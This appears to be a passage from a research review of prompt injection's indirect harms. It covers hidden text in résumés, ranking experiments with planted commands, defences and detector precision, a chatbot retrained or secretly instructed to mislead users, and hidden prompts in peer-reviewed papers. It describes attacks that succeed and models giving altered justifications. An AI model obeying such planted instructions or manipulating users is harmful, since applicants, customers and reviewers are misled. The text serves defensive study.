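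The detector flagged 2,030 résumés, or about 1%. Zhang and colleagues call this a lower bound because the detector may miss some cases, but it also raises false alarms, which inflate the count. They ran a second detector on 62,029 of the résumés, comparing an image of each page with the text extracted from it, and checked samples of the results by hand. Their figures imply that about 724 of these résumés (1.17%) contained deliberately hidden text, slightly fewer than the 793 (1.28%) that the first detector flagged.

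The estimate would be higher if both detectors missed some cases. The team found no missed cases in a sample of 100 unflagged résumés, but a sample that small cannot rule out a miss rate of about 3%, or some 1,800 further cases. The true share could therefore be as high as 4%. Industry figures vary even more. Dodds (2025), in *Can AI ‘prompt-injections’ actually help you land a job interview?*, reports that the hiring platform Greenhouse estimates the share at 1% of applications. The staffing company ManpowerGroup told Dodds that it had found hidden text in roughly 10% of the résumés it scanned with a new system.

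The practice is older than the current generation of AI. In the tracking-system collection, the flagged share stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from 2019 to the end of 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024, and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. The share fell similarly in the newer collection, from around 1.5% to around 1.0%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise and that fear of getting caught caused the fall, but they cannot test either explanation with their data.

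*Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (Kingery, 2026), a Duke University article about the same research, reports a more alarming sevenfold rise in the number of manipulated résumés between July 2024 and November 2025. Because the rate fell from 1.5% to 1.0%, a sevenfold rise in the count would mean that the total number of résumés grew about tenfold.

### Keywords and commands

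Data injection, which adds information without giving a command, made up 90.5% of the cases of hidden text in the newer collection and 95.7% in the older one. Most of these applicants hid lists of skills, while others hid requirements copied from a job advertisement or additional work experience. In 2019, applicants aimed such text at software that searched résumés for keywords. They can hardly have meant it for language models, which few employers then used for screening.

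Explicit commands were rare. Based on the percentages, the two collections together contained about 140, or one for every 1,400 résumés. Around 60% of these combined several well-known tricks, and about 28% only asked for the job or a good rating. Zhang and colleagues found none of the strange-looking strings that researchers generate by computer to attack a particular model.

They suggest that keywords are popular because they work on more kinds of software. Many screening systems first sort a résumé into fields such as skills and education, then match them against the job's requirements. A command to hire the applicant fits none of the fields and may disappear at this stage, whereas a hidden skill goes into the list of skills.

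Hidden text can be true, as when an applicant who knows Python adds the word in white letters. When the team checked flagged résumés by hand, they asked whether the text was invisible and whether it seemed intended to influence the software. They could not check whether it was true because hireEZ had removed the applicants' identities. Some of these applicants may therefore have been as well qualified as they appeared to the software.

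The data also contain no hiring decisions, and the team did not test the attacks on working systems because doing so might have harmed real applicants. The study therefore shows how often people hide text, but not whether anyone gained or lost a job because of it.

### What a hidden sentence can gain

Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, measured how prompt injection affects the ranking of invented applicants. They had a model rank ten résumés for an IT support job, then added one sentence to one résumé and compared its new rank with the old one. The sentence either praised the applicant in general terms or instructed the model to rank the applicant first, and neither version mentioned a new qualification. They tested two pools of ten applicants, one in which everyone had five years of experience and one in which half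 had five years and half had ten.

The table shows the average number of places gained and, in brackets, how often the applicant's position improved.

| Applicant who adds the sentence | DeepSeek-V3.2, praise | DeepSeek-V3.2, command | GPT-4o-mini, praise | GPT-4o-mini, command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal pool | 4.2 (86%) | 4.1 (85%) | 0.6 (7%) | 2.4 (60%) |
| Mixed pool, ten years' experience | 1.5 (59%) | 2.0 (79%) | 0.1 (14%) | 1.0 (49%) |
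| Mixed pool, five years' experience | 3.0 (41%) | 6.5 (93%) | 0.0 (7%) | 2.6 (46%) |

The gains on DeepSeek-V3.2 are close to the maximum. In the equal pool, the average starting position is 5.5, so an applicant who always moved to first place would gain 4.5 places on average. In the mixed pool, the five less experienced applicants cannot start lower than eighth on average, so a gain of 6.5 places means their average final position was 1.5 or better. Baxi and colleagues write that weaker candidates can "occasionally" outrank stronger ones, but with a command and this model, they normally did.

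Praise had little effect on GPT-4o-mini, but commands had much more. The two models differ so much that an employer cannot assume either figure holds for a third. *AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (2025) tested nine models on résumé screening and also found large differences, and some kinds of attack succeeded more than 80% of the time.

The advantage shrinks as more applicants use the trick, because only one of them can come first. Suppose that *k* of the ten applicants add the sentence and the model places all of them at the top in random order. Their average position is then (*k* + 1)/2, and their average gain is

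$$5.5-\frac{k+1}{2}=\frac{10-k}{2}.$$

Under the formula, one applicant who adds the sentence gains 4.5 places, five gain 2.5 places each, and ten gain nothing. The actual gains on DeepSeek-V3.2 fell faster. Hardly anyone's position improved once about eight of the ten had added the sentence, although the formula still gives each of them one place. Competition for the top positions therefore cannot fully explain the decline. The model may also give less weight to a sentence that appears in most of the résumés.

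Baxi and colleagues found that each manipulator benefits most when manipulation is rare, and they conclude that screening is most vulnerable then. But applicants gain places only at others' expense, so when manipulation is common, a small gain for each manipulator can mean a larger loss for each honest applicant. If eight of ten applicants gain a quarter of a place each, the two who did not cheat lose a whole place each. The severity of the attack therefore depends on how other applicants behave, as well as on the model and the planted sentence.

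At the rate found in the hireEZ data, if manipulators are spread evenly, about nine in ten pools of ten applicants would contain no hidden text, and nearly all the others would contain one résumé with it. Manipulators thus seem to be rare enough in real hiring for a lone one to gain the most. However, the experiment used a single job and did not follow applicants to a shortlist or an interview. It also tested hidden praise and commands, while most real applicants who hide text add skills and experience, so it gives little evidence of how well the most common trick works.

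Evidence from real job applications is anecdotal. Mike Peditto, a recruitment consultant, told Dodds that he could not think of a legitimate applicant tracking system that hidden prompts would fool. Two jobseekers had told *The New York Times* that they got more interviews after adding hidden prompts to their applications.

### Protecting the screening model

An employer can reduce the effect of hidden commands without identifying who sent them. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested this with four openly available models and invented résumés for 14 jobs in India. The planted text included demands to shortlist the applicant, claims that a manager had approved an exception, and requests to accept loosely related experience as meeting the requirements.

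The researchers compared an unprotected résumé with four protected versions. All four included a warning that the résumé was evidence and could not change the rules. Three also marked the résumé's text by putting tags around it, replacing every space with a symbol, or encoding the whole document. Compliance with the planted commands fell from about 96% without protection to under 6% with it.

That result did not hold for every combination of model and defence. The warning alone stopped every attack on GPT-OSS-120B. MiniMax-M3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro improved considerably when symbols replaced the spaces, but Nemotron-3-Ultra kept following the hidden instructions. In one of the set-ups in *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, a defence written into the prompt lowered the average attack success rate only from 53.8% to 51.2%. An employer has to test a defence on the model it uses, and again after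 changing models.

Roy and colleagues also examined insiders, like a dishonest colleague who asks the system to waive a requirement for a friend. Without controls, the models obeyed such requests 65% of the time. When the software supplied the sender's permissions and marked the request as user text, the rate fell to about 1%. Three of the four models still carried out every request from someone with the proper authority.

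*ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) makes a more sweeping claim, reporting that separating the résumé from the instructions stopped every attack in its test. But the test used 104 synthetic documents and a simulated screener instead of a language model. The simulation follows commands only outside the marked sections, so it cannot follow any in a résumé placed inside one. The trouble with Nemotron-3-Ultra suggests that a real model may still follow them.

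None of these warnings protects against data injection, because a hidden list of skills contains no command for the model to ignore. A better remedy is to strip the résumé of anything invisible to a human reader before the model receives it, as Barach's software does in its first step. This also avoids accusing anyone of cheating. An applicant loses nothing if the software deletes part of a watermark by mistake, but could lose an interview over a mistaken accusation.

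### The cost of catching manipulators

Employers who do want to identify manipulators face a problem of arithmetic, because nearly all applicants are honest. Zhang and colleagues tested three general-purpose injection detectors on 10,000 résumés, of which 100 contained hidden text. One of them, DataSentinel, had a recall of 87%, meaning that it caught 87 of the 100. Its precision, the share of flags that were right, was only 0.9%. The total number of flags was therefore about

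$$\frac{87}{0.009}\approx 9{,}667.$$

Subtracting the 87 correct flags leaves about 9,580 honest applicants who were wrongly flagged, or 97% of the 9,900 in the test. Because the precision figure is rounded, the true share could be as low as 92%. Either way, DataSentinel flagged a larger share of honest résumés than of manipulated ones, and an employer who picked résumés at random would have done slightly better.

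By contrast, the two other detectors wrongly flagged few honest applicants, but each missed at least 93 of the 100 manipulated résumés, mainly because they search for commands. PromptArmor flagged 12 résumés, 7 of them correctly, and PromptGuard flagged 11, 5 of them correctly.

Even a far better detector would struggle with such a low base rate, which is the share of résumés that contain hidden text. If the base rate is *b*, the recall is *r*, and the detector wrongly flags a share *f* of honest résumés, then

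$$\text{precision}=\frac{b\,r}{b\,r+(1-b)\,f}.$$

If 100 of 10,000 applicants submit manipulated résumés, a detector that catches 87% of manipulated résumés and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones would flag 87 manipulators and 99 honest applicants, a precision of 47%. A recruiter who rejected everyone it flagged would turn away more honest applicants than dishonest ones.

The detector the team designed for résumés does much better, with a precision of 86.1%. It wrongly flags only about one honest applicant in 550, but roughly one flag in seven is still wrong, or about 280 of the 2,030 flags in the full study. Typical causes of these errors are decorative text in the background colour, scraps of watermark left by file-conversion software, and unusual headers or footers. Barach reports a precision of 100%, but on synthetic résumés that had not been through years of templates and file conversions.

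The 86.1% figure also excludes some of the résumés on which errors seem likely. The comparison omits a quarter of the newer collection, mostly because the second detector timed out on long documents, especially those with tables or several columns. If design elements cause false alarms, elaborate layouts could well cause more of them.

An employer could reduce the errors by acting only when both detectors agree. The team checked 100 résumés that both had flagged, and all of them contained deliberately hidden text. This rule would still catch about 71% of the estimated 724 cases. The second detector takes 25 seconds and costs about 1.3 cents per résumé, compared with 1.35 seconds and a hundredth of a cent for the first. Running it only on résumés that the first has flagged would cost very little.

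A correct flag still does not show who hid the text. Tianlong Chen, one of the researchers, told Kingery that some applicants may not have known their templates contained hidden text. Max Leaming of ManpowerGroup told Dodds that recruiters or companies that send out résumés for a fee could also have added it. According to Peditto, most recruiters refuse to talk to applicants they catch. Someone who downloaded a free template could therefore lose an interview because of text they had never seen.

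### Whether human reviewers would notice

Companies often rely on a person to catch the software's mistakes, and Kingery says humans make all the final screening decisions at hireEZ. Whether this helps depends on what the reviewer sees. Peditto says tracking systems usually display all the text in a résumé, including text the applicant tried to hide, so a recruiter who reads the extracted version would probably spot a command. A recruiter who sees only a score and a short explanation has much less information for detecting one.

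An attack may also distort the model's explanation of its decision. Roy and colleagues examined 2,191 attempts, made by an insider or through a résumé, to reverse the model's original decision. Of these, 93 succeeded, and in every one the model's justification contained a new fault. In one example, the model changed its assessment of an unmet requirement to "met" and gave reasons to match. A reviewer could discover the error by comparing these reasons with the résumé, but the explanation alone would support the wrong decision.

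Some misleading explanations contain no false statement to check. In a case study from *Trojan Horses in Recruiting* (Wirth, 2026), a manipulated model's output defended the weakest of three applicants for a job in Germany on the grounds that he would fit in best as a native German speaker. A reviewer might accept this as a reasonable preference, but it could also disadvantage applicants because of their national origin.

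The best evidence on how far people follow a biased AI recommendation comes from an experiment without prompt injection. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) analysed decisions by 528 people in the United States. In each round, participants had four minutes to choose three of five applicants for interview. Two applicants were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and these four had résumés of similar quality. The fifth was clearly unqualified. The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations so they could control the degree of bias.

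In the widely quoted result, people favoured the AI's preferred group up to 90% of the time. That figure is for well-paid jobs, such as construction manager or nurse practitioner, with "severe" bias, where the AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. Favouring a group meant choosing both of its candidates and only one from the other group. Every valid choice had this form, so the results convert into the selection-rate ratios in the last column of the table.

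| Recommendations for well-paid jobs | How often the AI favoured White candidates | How often participants did | Ratio between the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | 0.99 |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 0.98 |
| Moderate bias for White candidates | 74% | 75% | 0.71 |
| Severe bias for White candidates | 100% | 90% | 0.58 |
| Moderate bias against White candidates | 26% | 25% | 0.71 |
| Severe bias against White candidates | 0% | 9% | 0.57 |

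The moderate-bias conditions matter more than the 90% figure because Wilson and colleagues based the size of that bias on the behaviour of three real language models. Participants reproduced the bias almost exactly, and the resulting ratio of selection rates, 0.71, is already below the four-fifths guideline. Severe bias led participants to favour the AI's preferred group about 85% of the time when choosing candidates for low-paid jobs. The recommendations influenced even participants who considered them poor.

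Professional recruiters might behave differently, because the participants came from an online panel and many had little or no hiring experience. The four main candidates were also about equally good, so following the AI did not lead to a worse choice. People might resist more if a hidden command pushed a plainly weaker applicant to the top. Yet participants selected the unqualified fifth applicant in 345 of 2,300 rounds (15%), although the AI never recommended that person. The researchers excluded those rounds as failures of attention, but recruiters who have about a minute for each résumé may have similar lapses.

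### From hidden text to discrimination

Each of these studies covers part of how a hidden instruction could lead to discrimination. For that to happen, the hidden text or the defence against it would also have to disadvantage one group more than another.

Roy and colleagues tested for bias by putting different names on the same résumé. They found no statistically significant differences between Indian surnames associated with different castes in any of the four models. When they used names associated with racial and ethnic groups in the United States, three models again showed no significant differences, but Nemotron-3-Ultra showed 29 between groups. It gave the same surgeon's résumé a median score of 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names. The order of the résumés had a more general effect. When Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro were each shown two résumés,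 they chose the stronger one less than half the time if it came first.

The tests that compared names included no attacks, so the results cannot show whether a hidden command works better on résumés with one kind of name than with another. The researchers could test this by combining materials they already have.

The hireEZ data allow a rough comparison of flag rates by region. In the newer collection, the detector flagged 1.29% of résumés from Asia and 1.01% of those from North America. If an employer rejected every flagged applicant, 98.71% of applicants from Asia and 98.99% of those from North America would pass this stage, a selection-rate ratio of 0.997. Résumés from Asia were flagged about 28% more often, but flags are so rare that the difference hardly affects who gets through.

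So these figures alone do not show disparate impact, but they do not rule it out, since most flags are probably correct and Zhang and colleagues do not report how often the detector was wrong about each group. Region is not a protected characteristic in American employment law. National origin is, but a person's location is a poor guide to national origin. False alarms could still affect some groups more, for instance if they rely more on free templates or file converters, but nobody has shown that this happens.

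Successful manipulation would also barely change the overall ratio at these rates. Suppose an employer normally selects 20% of applicants, hidden text always succeeds, and all the flags are correct. The employer would then select 21.0% of applicants from Asia and 20.8% of those from North America, a ratio of 0.99. A large disparity would require manipulation to be much more common, or concentrated among certain applicants for certain jobs.

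Pooled data can hide such concentrations. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied about four million applications that the company pymetrics assessed between 2018 and 2022. Across all jobs combined, every racial group's selection-rate ratio was above 0.8. But among individual jobs with enough data, about 11% showed adverse impact on Black applicants, and 26% of Black applicants' applications went to jobs with such an impact. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) illustrates this with the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse work but rarely for finance, so the two patterns cancel out when averaged.

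The pymetrics software judged people by how they played online games, so hidden text in a résumé did not affect the result. An investigator studying a résumé-screening system would have to separate such existing bias from any effect of hidden text.

The evidence is strongest for three separate findings: applicants hide text in real résumés, a planted sentence can change how some models rank candidates, and people tend to follow a biased recommendation. It is an inference that hidden text has changed real hiring decisions, and that the people it displaces, or whom detectors wrongly accuse, come disproportionately from one group. The experiment on human reviewers does not establish either point, because it used an AI that already favoured candidates of a particular race, and none of the résumé attacks described here has been shown to produce that kind of bias.

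## Trust: when people rely on a compromised system and when they stop

People can follow advice they think is poor, as some did in the hiring experiment, so an attack can affect their trust and their actions differently. *Trust* is a person's attitude toward a system, roughly the expectation that it will serve them well. *Trustworthiness* is whether the system deserves that trust, and *reliance* is whether the person acts on its output.

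Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, compare trust with trustworthiness using Lee and See's model. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. More trust than that is overtrust, and less is undertrust.

An attack can turn calibrated trust into overtrust without any change in the person. Suppose a bank's chatbot works well on Monday and someone hijacks it on Tuesday. A customer who trusts it equally on both days trusts it too much on Tuesday. While the attack stays hidden, it has effects outside the chatbot because such customers act on what they read. Once they learn of it, they may sensibly stop trusting that chatbot, but they may also stop trusting other chatbots that nobody has attacked.

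### Following a compromised chatbot

Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025), in *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, tested what people do while an attack is still hidden. They recruited 15 Windows users who did not work in cybersecurity and told them the study was about how useful a new security chatbot was. Each participant set up a work laptop in five tasks: choosing a password, configuring the firewall, installing antivirus software, deciding whether to encrypt the disk and setting the screen lock. An uncompromised model answered questions during the first three tasks. For the last two, the researchers secretly switched to a model they had trained to give bad advice with plausible reasons, such as the claim that modern practice no longer requires long passwords. They varied the order of the tasks so that every topic came up with both models.

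Retraining a model puts users in much the same position as prompt injection does, although the method is different, because a chatbot that had been helpful starts giving them bad advice. Eight participants followed all the bad advice and four followed some of it. In total, they completed 16 of the 30 compromised tasks in the way the bad model recommended. That rate, 53%, is a rough estimate of how often people act on a wrong answer, which the medical experiments on prompt injection did not measure.

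Many participants had noticed that something was wrong. Lit and colleagues classed participants as trusting the chatbot in 34 of 42 rated tasks with the sound model (81%), but in only 11 of 28 with the bad one (39%). People followed the bad advice more often than they trusted the chatbot. One participant had "little confidence" in the firewall instructions but followed them because they had no experience with firewalls. Another trusted the chatbot but ignored its advice to leave the disk unencrypted, and asked it for the steps to encrypt the disk.

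Participants' prior knowledge affected whether they trusted the chatbot. Five of the six who were told to disable the screen lock or set it to a very long delay distrusted the chatbot. Four of six trusted it when it recommended running two antivirus programs at once, which is also bad advice but sounds like extra protection. Participants also tended to judge the advice by the directions that came with it. The bad model still guided them correctly through the Windows menus, and one participant's trust rose after it gave accurate directions to a setting that it wrongly advised switching off. An attacker who leaves most of a chatbot's help intact may therefore keep its users' trust.

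The figure would probably be lower than 53% in everyday use, because participants were told to act on the chatbot's advice and, without internet access, had little else to go on. However, the gap between trust and reliance may be wider than measured. The researchers classified middle trust ratings partly by what the participant had done, which makes the two measures agree more often.

### Persuasive explanations for wrong answers

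Better explanations may not help people notice a compromised system. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) showed 205 people 40 questions each, with an AI's answer and a short explanation. Ten answers were correct and 30 were wrong. The explanations for the wrong answers followed the same templates as those for the correct ones, and some included citations or had a reassuring tone. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and gave the main reason for their rating.

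| Ratings | Average trust, correct answers | Average trust, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Based on the explanation | 4.59 | 4.53 |
| Based on the participant's own knowledge | 5.76 | 4.47 |
| Easy questions | 4.98 | 3.69 |
| Mathematics and logic | 4.98 | 3.95 |
| Business and management | 4.56 | 5.07 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 4.76 | 5.10 |

About 65% of ratings were based on the explanation, and in those cases people could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones. In business and medicine, they trusted the wrong answers more. Fan and colleagues found that the most persuasive explanations imitated experts by combining a neutral tone with citations, statistics or formal proofs. The study measured only attitudes. Participants never had to give their own answer, so the ratings do not show how many would have acted on a wrong one.

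Fan and colleagues also examined whether trust declines over a series of questions. They counted an attack as detected whenever a participant gave a trust rating of 1, 2 or 3. Longer runs of detected attacks went with lower trust in the next answer (a correlation of −0.28), and longer runs without an attack went with higher trust (0.32). This does not by itself show that people who catch an attack withdraw their trust, because someone who habitually gives low ratings will produce long runs of them and then another low rating, even if no answer affects that person's view of the next.

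The runs without an attack have a similar problem. Fan and colleagues describe trust rising after ten sound explanations in a row, but each participant saw only ten correct answers, scattered at random among 40. The chance that all ten came one after another is

$$\frac{31}{\binom{40}{10}}\approx\frac{1}{27{,}000{,}000}.$$

The long runs presumably consisted of high ratings, whether or not the answers were correct. If so, both correlations may mainly reflect that some people are more trusting than others.

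Other results from the same study suggest little lasting change in trust. Whether the previous answer had been right or wrong made almost no difference to the next rating (0.01 points). Average trust fell by 0.005 points per question, or 0.2 over the session, which fatigue could also explain. When participants rated their trust in AI generally before and after the session, 10.1% moved from "somewhat trust" to "neutral" and 10.9% moved the other way. Nobody had told them that most of the answers were wrong, so the study provides little evidence about what people do once they know.

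### After people learn the truth

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 488 Americans asked a chatbot for advice on a topic such as managing money. The chatbot had secret instructions to steer them towards something harmful, such as risky financial decisions. After the chatbot's third reply, 238 participants began to see on-screen warnings about its manipulative tactics, while the other 250 saw none. Afterwards, the researchers told everyone what the chatbot had been trying to do.

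Participants' beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim on a 100-point scale without warnings, and 3.3 points with them. The warned group also thought much less of the chatbot's ethics and intentions, but the two groups differed less over whether it was capable. That is reasonable, because a hijacked system may be as capable as before but used for someone else's purposes.

Late disclosure helped less than early warning. On a scale from 1 to 7, the unwarned group's intention to act on at least some of the advice fell from 4.24 to 3.63 after disclosure. The warned group's intention was already down to 3.23 before disclosure and fell to 2.81 afterwards. A company that notifies customers after an attack cannot assume that they will disregard all the advice from the compromised system.

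Smith and colleagues also asked about AI assistants in general, before the conversation and again after revealing the truth.

| Statement about AI assistants (1–7) | Unwarned group, before and after | Warned group, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| They give useful and competent advice | 5.26, 5.04 | 5.22, 4.84 |
| They have users' best interests in mind | 4.60, 4.54 | 4.61, 4.18 |
| They are honest about what they are trying to do | 5.03, 4.52 | 4.83, 4.26 |
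| I would act on their advice without double-checking | 3.29, 2.99 | 3.47, 3.07 |

Every average rating fell, and only the smallest drop, from 4.60 to 4.54, could easily be chance. One dishonest chatbot seems to have made people slightly more suspicious of all chatbots. But no group talked to a harmless chatbot, so some of the decline may come from having a long conversation with any chatbot, or from answering questions about trust twice. People also gave their second ratings minutes after the reveal, and their trust may have recovered by the following week. Some of the decline is also justified, because people who have learned that a chatbot can have a hidden aim have good reason to double-check.

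The warnings in this experiment were unusually accurate because the software read the tactics from the chatbot's own plan, which a real product could not do with a hijacked model. When Smith and colleagues tried to identify the tactics from the text alone, their classifier barely agreed with human judges. Warnings based on such a classifier would often flag honest answers and could lead people to distrust those answers.

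A survey of 192 people, nearly all in Germany and Switzerland, offers a comparison with ordinary errors. Ryser and colleagues asked them about hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that language models produce without any attacker. Among the 187 who used such models, 49% said their trust had not changed, 20% said it had fallen slightly and 31% said it had fallen a lot. Trust may have stayed the same partly because some participants had been sceptical from the start, and about a third had never knowingly met a hallucination or were unsure. The survey itself caused some of the loss of trust, because it included an example of a hallucination. One participant wrote that it cast doubt on every answer AI had ever given them.

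Several participants said they adjusted their trust to the stakes, checking material for a university essay but not a trivial fact. This works reasonably well for accidental errors but less well against an attacker, who can choose the answers people are least likely to check. The percentages therefore do not predict how people would react to a security incident.

To find out whether real incidents change public trust, researchers would have to survey the same people before and after an incident became public, and compare those who had heard of it with those who had not. They would also have to ask whom or what people trusted less. A customer who read about the flaw in Bunq's assistant might think worse of Bunq, of the company that made the model, of chatbots or of banks. Only the first two concern a provider's reputation, which is the form of lost trust that the AI Security Map records. If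 the customer moves to a rival bank and uses its chatbot, Bunq has lost business but the customer's trust in AI has not fallen.

### Prompts hidden in scientific papers

The best-documented dispute over trust and prompt injection is about scientists' trust in one another. Before a conference or journal accepts a paper, other researchers review it, some with the help of chatbots. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that at least 15.8% of reviews for ICLR 2024, a large machine-learning conference, were AI-assisted. An author can therefore try to influence a review by hiding instructions to the chatbot in the paper in white or tiny text, as some applicants do in résumés.

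In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported hidden prompts in papers from 14 institutions in eight countries, including Japan, South Korea and China, according to the AI Incident Database's *Report 5475* (2025). Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, found 18 such papers on arXiv, a website where researchers post work before or during review. *Nature* independently found 18, all related to computer science, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers*. Ten of Lin's 18 contained only an instruction to give a positive review. Others instructed the model to recommend acceptance, and three specified which strengths to praise and which trivial weaknesses to mention. Much of the wording was nearly identical, which suggests that authors copied it from one another. The true number is probably higher,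 because a careful author would remove the prompt before posting the paper.

There is little sign that these prompts worked. In a simple test of one prompt described in *Publish to Perish* (2025), the chatbot still included negative points when told to leave them out, and its review was very positive even without the prompt. Lin found that hidden prompts had no effect when the user explicitly asked for criticism. Stronger attacks do better in experiments, and Lin cites one that raised average scores from 5.34 to 7.99. Lin also reports a 98.6% success rate for hidden instructions, but this matches a result that Wang, Li and colleagues report for harmless marker phrases, which are much easier to get into a review than undeserved praise. They conclude that there is still limited evidence that hidden prompts have changed conference decisions.

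Some authors defended the prompts as a trap for lazy reviewers who used AI against the rules. *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (2025), published on the Blog of the APA, connects the practice to frustration with AI-written reviews and with editors who did not step in. The grievance may be fair, but Lin points out that a real trap would ask for something useless to the author, such as a review of a different paper. The organisers of ICML, another large machine-learning conference, took the same view in a 2025 statement quoted by Willison (2025). They called prompts that seek favourable reviews misconduct, even where the rules forbid reviewers to use AI, just as an author who bribes a reviewer is at fault even though the reviewer is not allowed to accept the bribe. They accepted prompts that only detect AI use.

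A year later ICML used such prompts itself. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers hid an instruction in every submitted paper, telling any language model to include two phrases drawn at random from a list of 170,000. Among reviewers who had agreed not to use AI, they found the phrases in 795 reviews by 506 people, and someone checked each case by hand. The organisers put the chance of even one false accusation among these reviews at 0.0001.

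The conference deleted those reviews and rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because each paper's designated reviewer had broken the agreement. Co-authors could therefore lose a paper because of what a colleague did. Agarwal and colleagues stressed that they were not judging the quality of the reviews. They justified the penalties as a way to protect "our trust in each other".

Some researchers thought hidden prompts had the opposite effect. When NeurIPS, a third machine-learning conference, adopted the method in 2026, the computer scientist Sören Auer objected that a trap that presumes bad faith "corrodes the relationship the whole system depends on". The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that Auer first rejected a paper because its authors seemed to have planted the prompt. Auer withdrew that objection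 after finding hidden text in a second paper and learning that the organisers had put it there. Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML, reported "overwhelming support" from researchers tired of pasted AI reviews, but this is an organiser's impression, not a survey result.

In this dispute, authors doubted that reviewers had read their papers, reviewers suspected authors of cheating, and some of both came to resent the organisers. Hardly anyone worried about trust in the chatbots. Readers of published research also had a stake, because they depend on reviewers to catch errors they cannot find themselves. The paper that Auer first rejected shows how suspicion can fall on innocent people, since hidden text looked like proof of guilt after a year of news about cheating authors.

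### Is lost trust a harm?

Companies and researchers often list loss of trust among the harms of an attack. The reasoning behind this can be set out in four steps:

1. People benefit from depending on systems and institutions that they cannot check for themselves.
2. They depend on them only if they trust them.
3. An attack that becomes known reduces trust.
4. Such an attack therefore deprives people of a benefit, which is a harm.

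The second step is too strong, because some of Lit and colleagues' participants followed advice they distrusted. The experiment by Smith and colleagues gives the third step some support, but the effect was small and measured only briefly. The main weakness is the first step, which holds only for systems that deserve the trust.

Suppose a correct answer saves a user *b* minutes, and acting on a wrong one costs *c* minutes. If a share *p* of the answers are correct, using them without checking saves time on average when

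$$p\,b>(1-p)\,c,\quad\text{or}\quad p>\frac{c}{b+c}.$$

If a correct answer saves a user 10 minutes and a wrong one wastes 90, the user breaks even when 90% of answers are correct. A chatbot that is right 95% of the time saves the user an average of 5 minutes per answer. If an attack lowers its accuracy to 85%, the user loses an average of 5 minutes per answer.

A user who stops trusting the attacked chatbot avoids losing that time, so the loss of trust is a benefit. The attack has still harmed the user in two ways. They lost 5 minutes on every answer they accepted while misled, and they no longer have a service that used to save them 5 minutes each time. If they also abandon a second chatbot that is still right 95% of the time, they lose another 5 minutes per answer. Only this last loss comes from misplaced distrust. Misplaced distrust causes the same loss if the company repairs the first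 chatbot but the user never returns.

Trust between people matters for more than the time it saves. A scientist might value working among colleagues who take each other at their word, even if constant checking would catch more cheats. Auer's objection appeals to something like this, and so does ICML's defence of its penalties. But the 506 reviewers had broken the agreement before anyone checked, so the authors whose papers they reviewed had already misplaced their trust. The organisers' search let those authors find out. Auer's objection is stronger for the honest reviewers, whom the conference tested without telling them.

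Treating every loss of trust as a harm would also make a company that concealed a breach appear to have caused less harm than one that admitted it, because customers who didn't know about the breach would go on trusting the company. An assessor can avoid this by counting unjustified trust as well as unjustified distrust, so that customers who rely on a compromised system because nobody has told them count as harmed too.

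## What a risk assessment has to count

An assessor who wants to count lost jobs, leaked data and misplaced trust together needs a definition of risk with room for all of them. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, supplied one that engineers still use. They proposed that a risk analysis answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each scenario $s_i$ comes with a probability $p_i$ and a measure of damage $x_i$, and the risk is the whole set of these triplets:

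$$R=\{\langle s_i,\,p_i,\,x_i\rangle\},\qquad i=1,\dots,N.$$

Many engineers use a shorter definition, which TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* also gives: the probability of an event multiplied by its consequences. This produces an expected value. Kaplan and Garrick considered this definition misleading and preferred "probability and consequence". Suppose one hiring tool wrongly rejects ten applicants every year, while another has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of wrongly rejecting 10,000. Both have an expected value of ten wrongful rejections a year, but an employer could correct ten far more easily than 10,000. Kaplan and Garrick therefore plotted the probability that damage would exceed each possible level, and treated the whole curve as the risk rather than its average.

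### What people change in each part

A risk assessment for résumé screening has to cover people and procedures as well as software. An engineer who looked only at the software might list only one scenario, in which the model obeys a hidden command. But a detector could also flag an applicant whose free template contained hidden text, and a recruiter could then reject them, even though nobody had attacked the system. Or a manager could move to another department, keep the permission to waive job requirements and use it for a friend, and the model would be doing what its permissions allowed.

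Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, an American analysis of nuclear accidents, pointed out that no list of scenarios is complete. Kaplan and Garrick answered that a list for any alternative to a reactor would be incomplete too. They also suggested adding a category for all the scenarios the analysts had not thought of, and estimating its probability partly from the fact that none of them had happened yet. That evidence is much weaker for indirect harms, because they can happen without anyone noticing.

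The likelihood of an attack also depends on what people choose to do. Zhang and colleagues found hidden text more often than average in the résumés of entry-level and executive applicants, and least often in those of managers. They suggest that competition for first jobs and the high stakes of top jobs tempt people to cheat. If so, a rate measured for one kind of job may be wrong for another.

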